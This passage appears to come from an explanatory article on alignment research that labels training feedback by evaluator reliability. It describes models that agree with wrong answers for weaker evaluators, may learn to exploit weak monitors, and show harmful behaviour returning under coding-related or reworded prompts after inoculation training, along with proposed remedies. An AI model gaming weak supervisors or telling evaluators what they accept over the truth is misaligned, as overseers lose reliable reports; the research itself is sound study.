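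The experiments avoided this difficulty because the researchers created the flawed feedback to fit the labels. Some real labels will be wrong, and overstating reliability is probably a worse error than understating it. If a team marks 50 answers as checked by an expert and 10 of them are wrong guesses, the model learns that experts are wrong a fifth of the time. If the team instead marks good answers as unchecked, it mostly wastes them.

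Lang and Forré's method cannot correct for a blind spot that every evaluator shares. If nobody ever notices a security hole, no amount of feedback can show what people think of security holes.

### Labels that show where supervision is weak

A model that adapts to its evaluator will behave worse for a weak one. Harris and colleagues' arithmetic model agreed with more wrong answers as the suggestibility given in the label rose, and a commenter on the online post warned that such a model could get better at exploiting weak monitors. Research on inoculation prompting suggests that the problem can persist after training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model gave no harmful answers to the standard test questions after further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, but it gave harmful answers again when the system prompt was related to coding.

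Rewording the label may not help. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked bad behaviour in training with an invented word and found that prompts often still brought the behaviour back when they negated the word or replaced it with English synonyms. A deployment label that reads "not graded by untrained staff" could therefore have the same effect as "graded by untrained staff".

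Developers can partly remedy this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts closer to the training prompt in the model's activations bring back more of the behaviour, so a team could check how close its deployment label is before using it. In *Conditional misalignment*, including written reasoning in the training data cut one model's harmful answers under the original training prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports less leakage when the good examples have varied, ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a further step, in which developers restore the training prompt and train the model to answer as it would without that prompt. A team could similarly train its model to give the customs lawyer's answer under every label.

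Hiding the weakness is not a safe alternative, because a capable model may infer it from a few wrong grades. With labels, the team at least knows which prompts to test.

### Supervisors the model has never met

The label used after training describes an evaluator who may not exist. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the 2021 report that inspired the method, gives the example of a model that detects tampering with a security camera when the people watching the footage do not. A label could describe an evaluator who sees everything that happens off camera, but no training example would come from such an evaluator.

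The model might not believe such a label. It could treat the labels as clues about the real team, and answer the "customs lawyer" as it would answer the support staff when they are at their best. Harris and colleagues expect a model to take a label seriously to some extent, because it is uncertain about its evaluator and has learned that labels are informative, but they are unsure about this and say it needs more study. If no lawyer will read the answer, the label is false and the model has good reason to doubt it. A team could instead ask the model to answer as it would for a customs lawyer, although that wording may work less well.

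Friedl and colleagues' second theorem applies here too. A model could learn to give the true answer when the label describes a perfect evaluator, or to give the answer the best real evaluator would accept. Both rules can fit the same training data, so labels do not rule out the second. The experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues offers only limited reassurance. Their model came to rely more on a source that had proved reliable in training, but an evaluator that did not appear in training has no such record.

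The political model responded sensibly to a label it had never seen, but it already knew how to write even-handedly before training. A harder test would use real evaluators of different strengths and keep the strongest out of training. The online post describes a plan for a similar test in programming, with graders that differ in size or in how long they can think. In the discussion below the post, the method's developers admit that no experiment can show the method surpassing the best available supervision, because someone would have to be able to judge the better answers.
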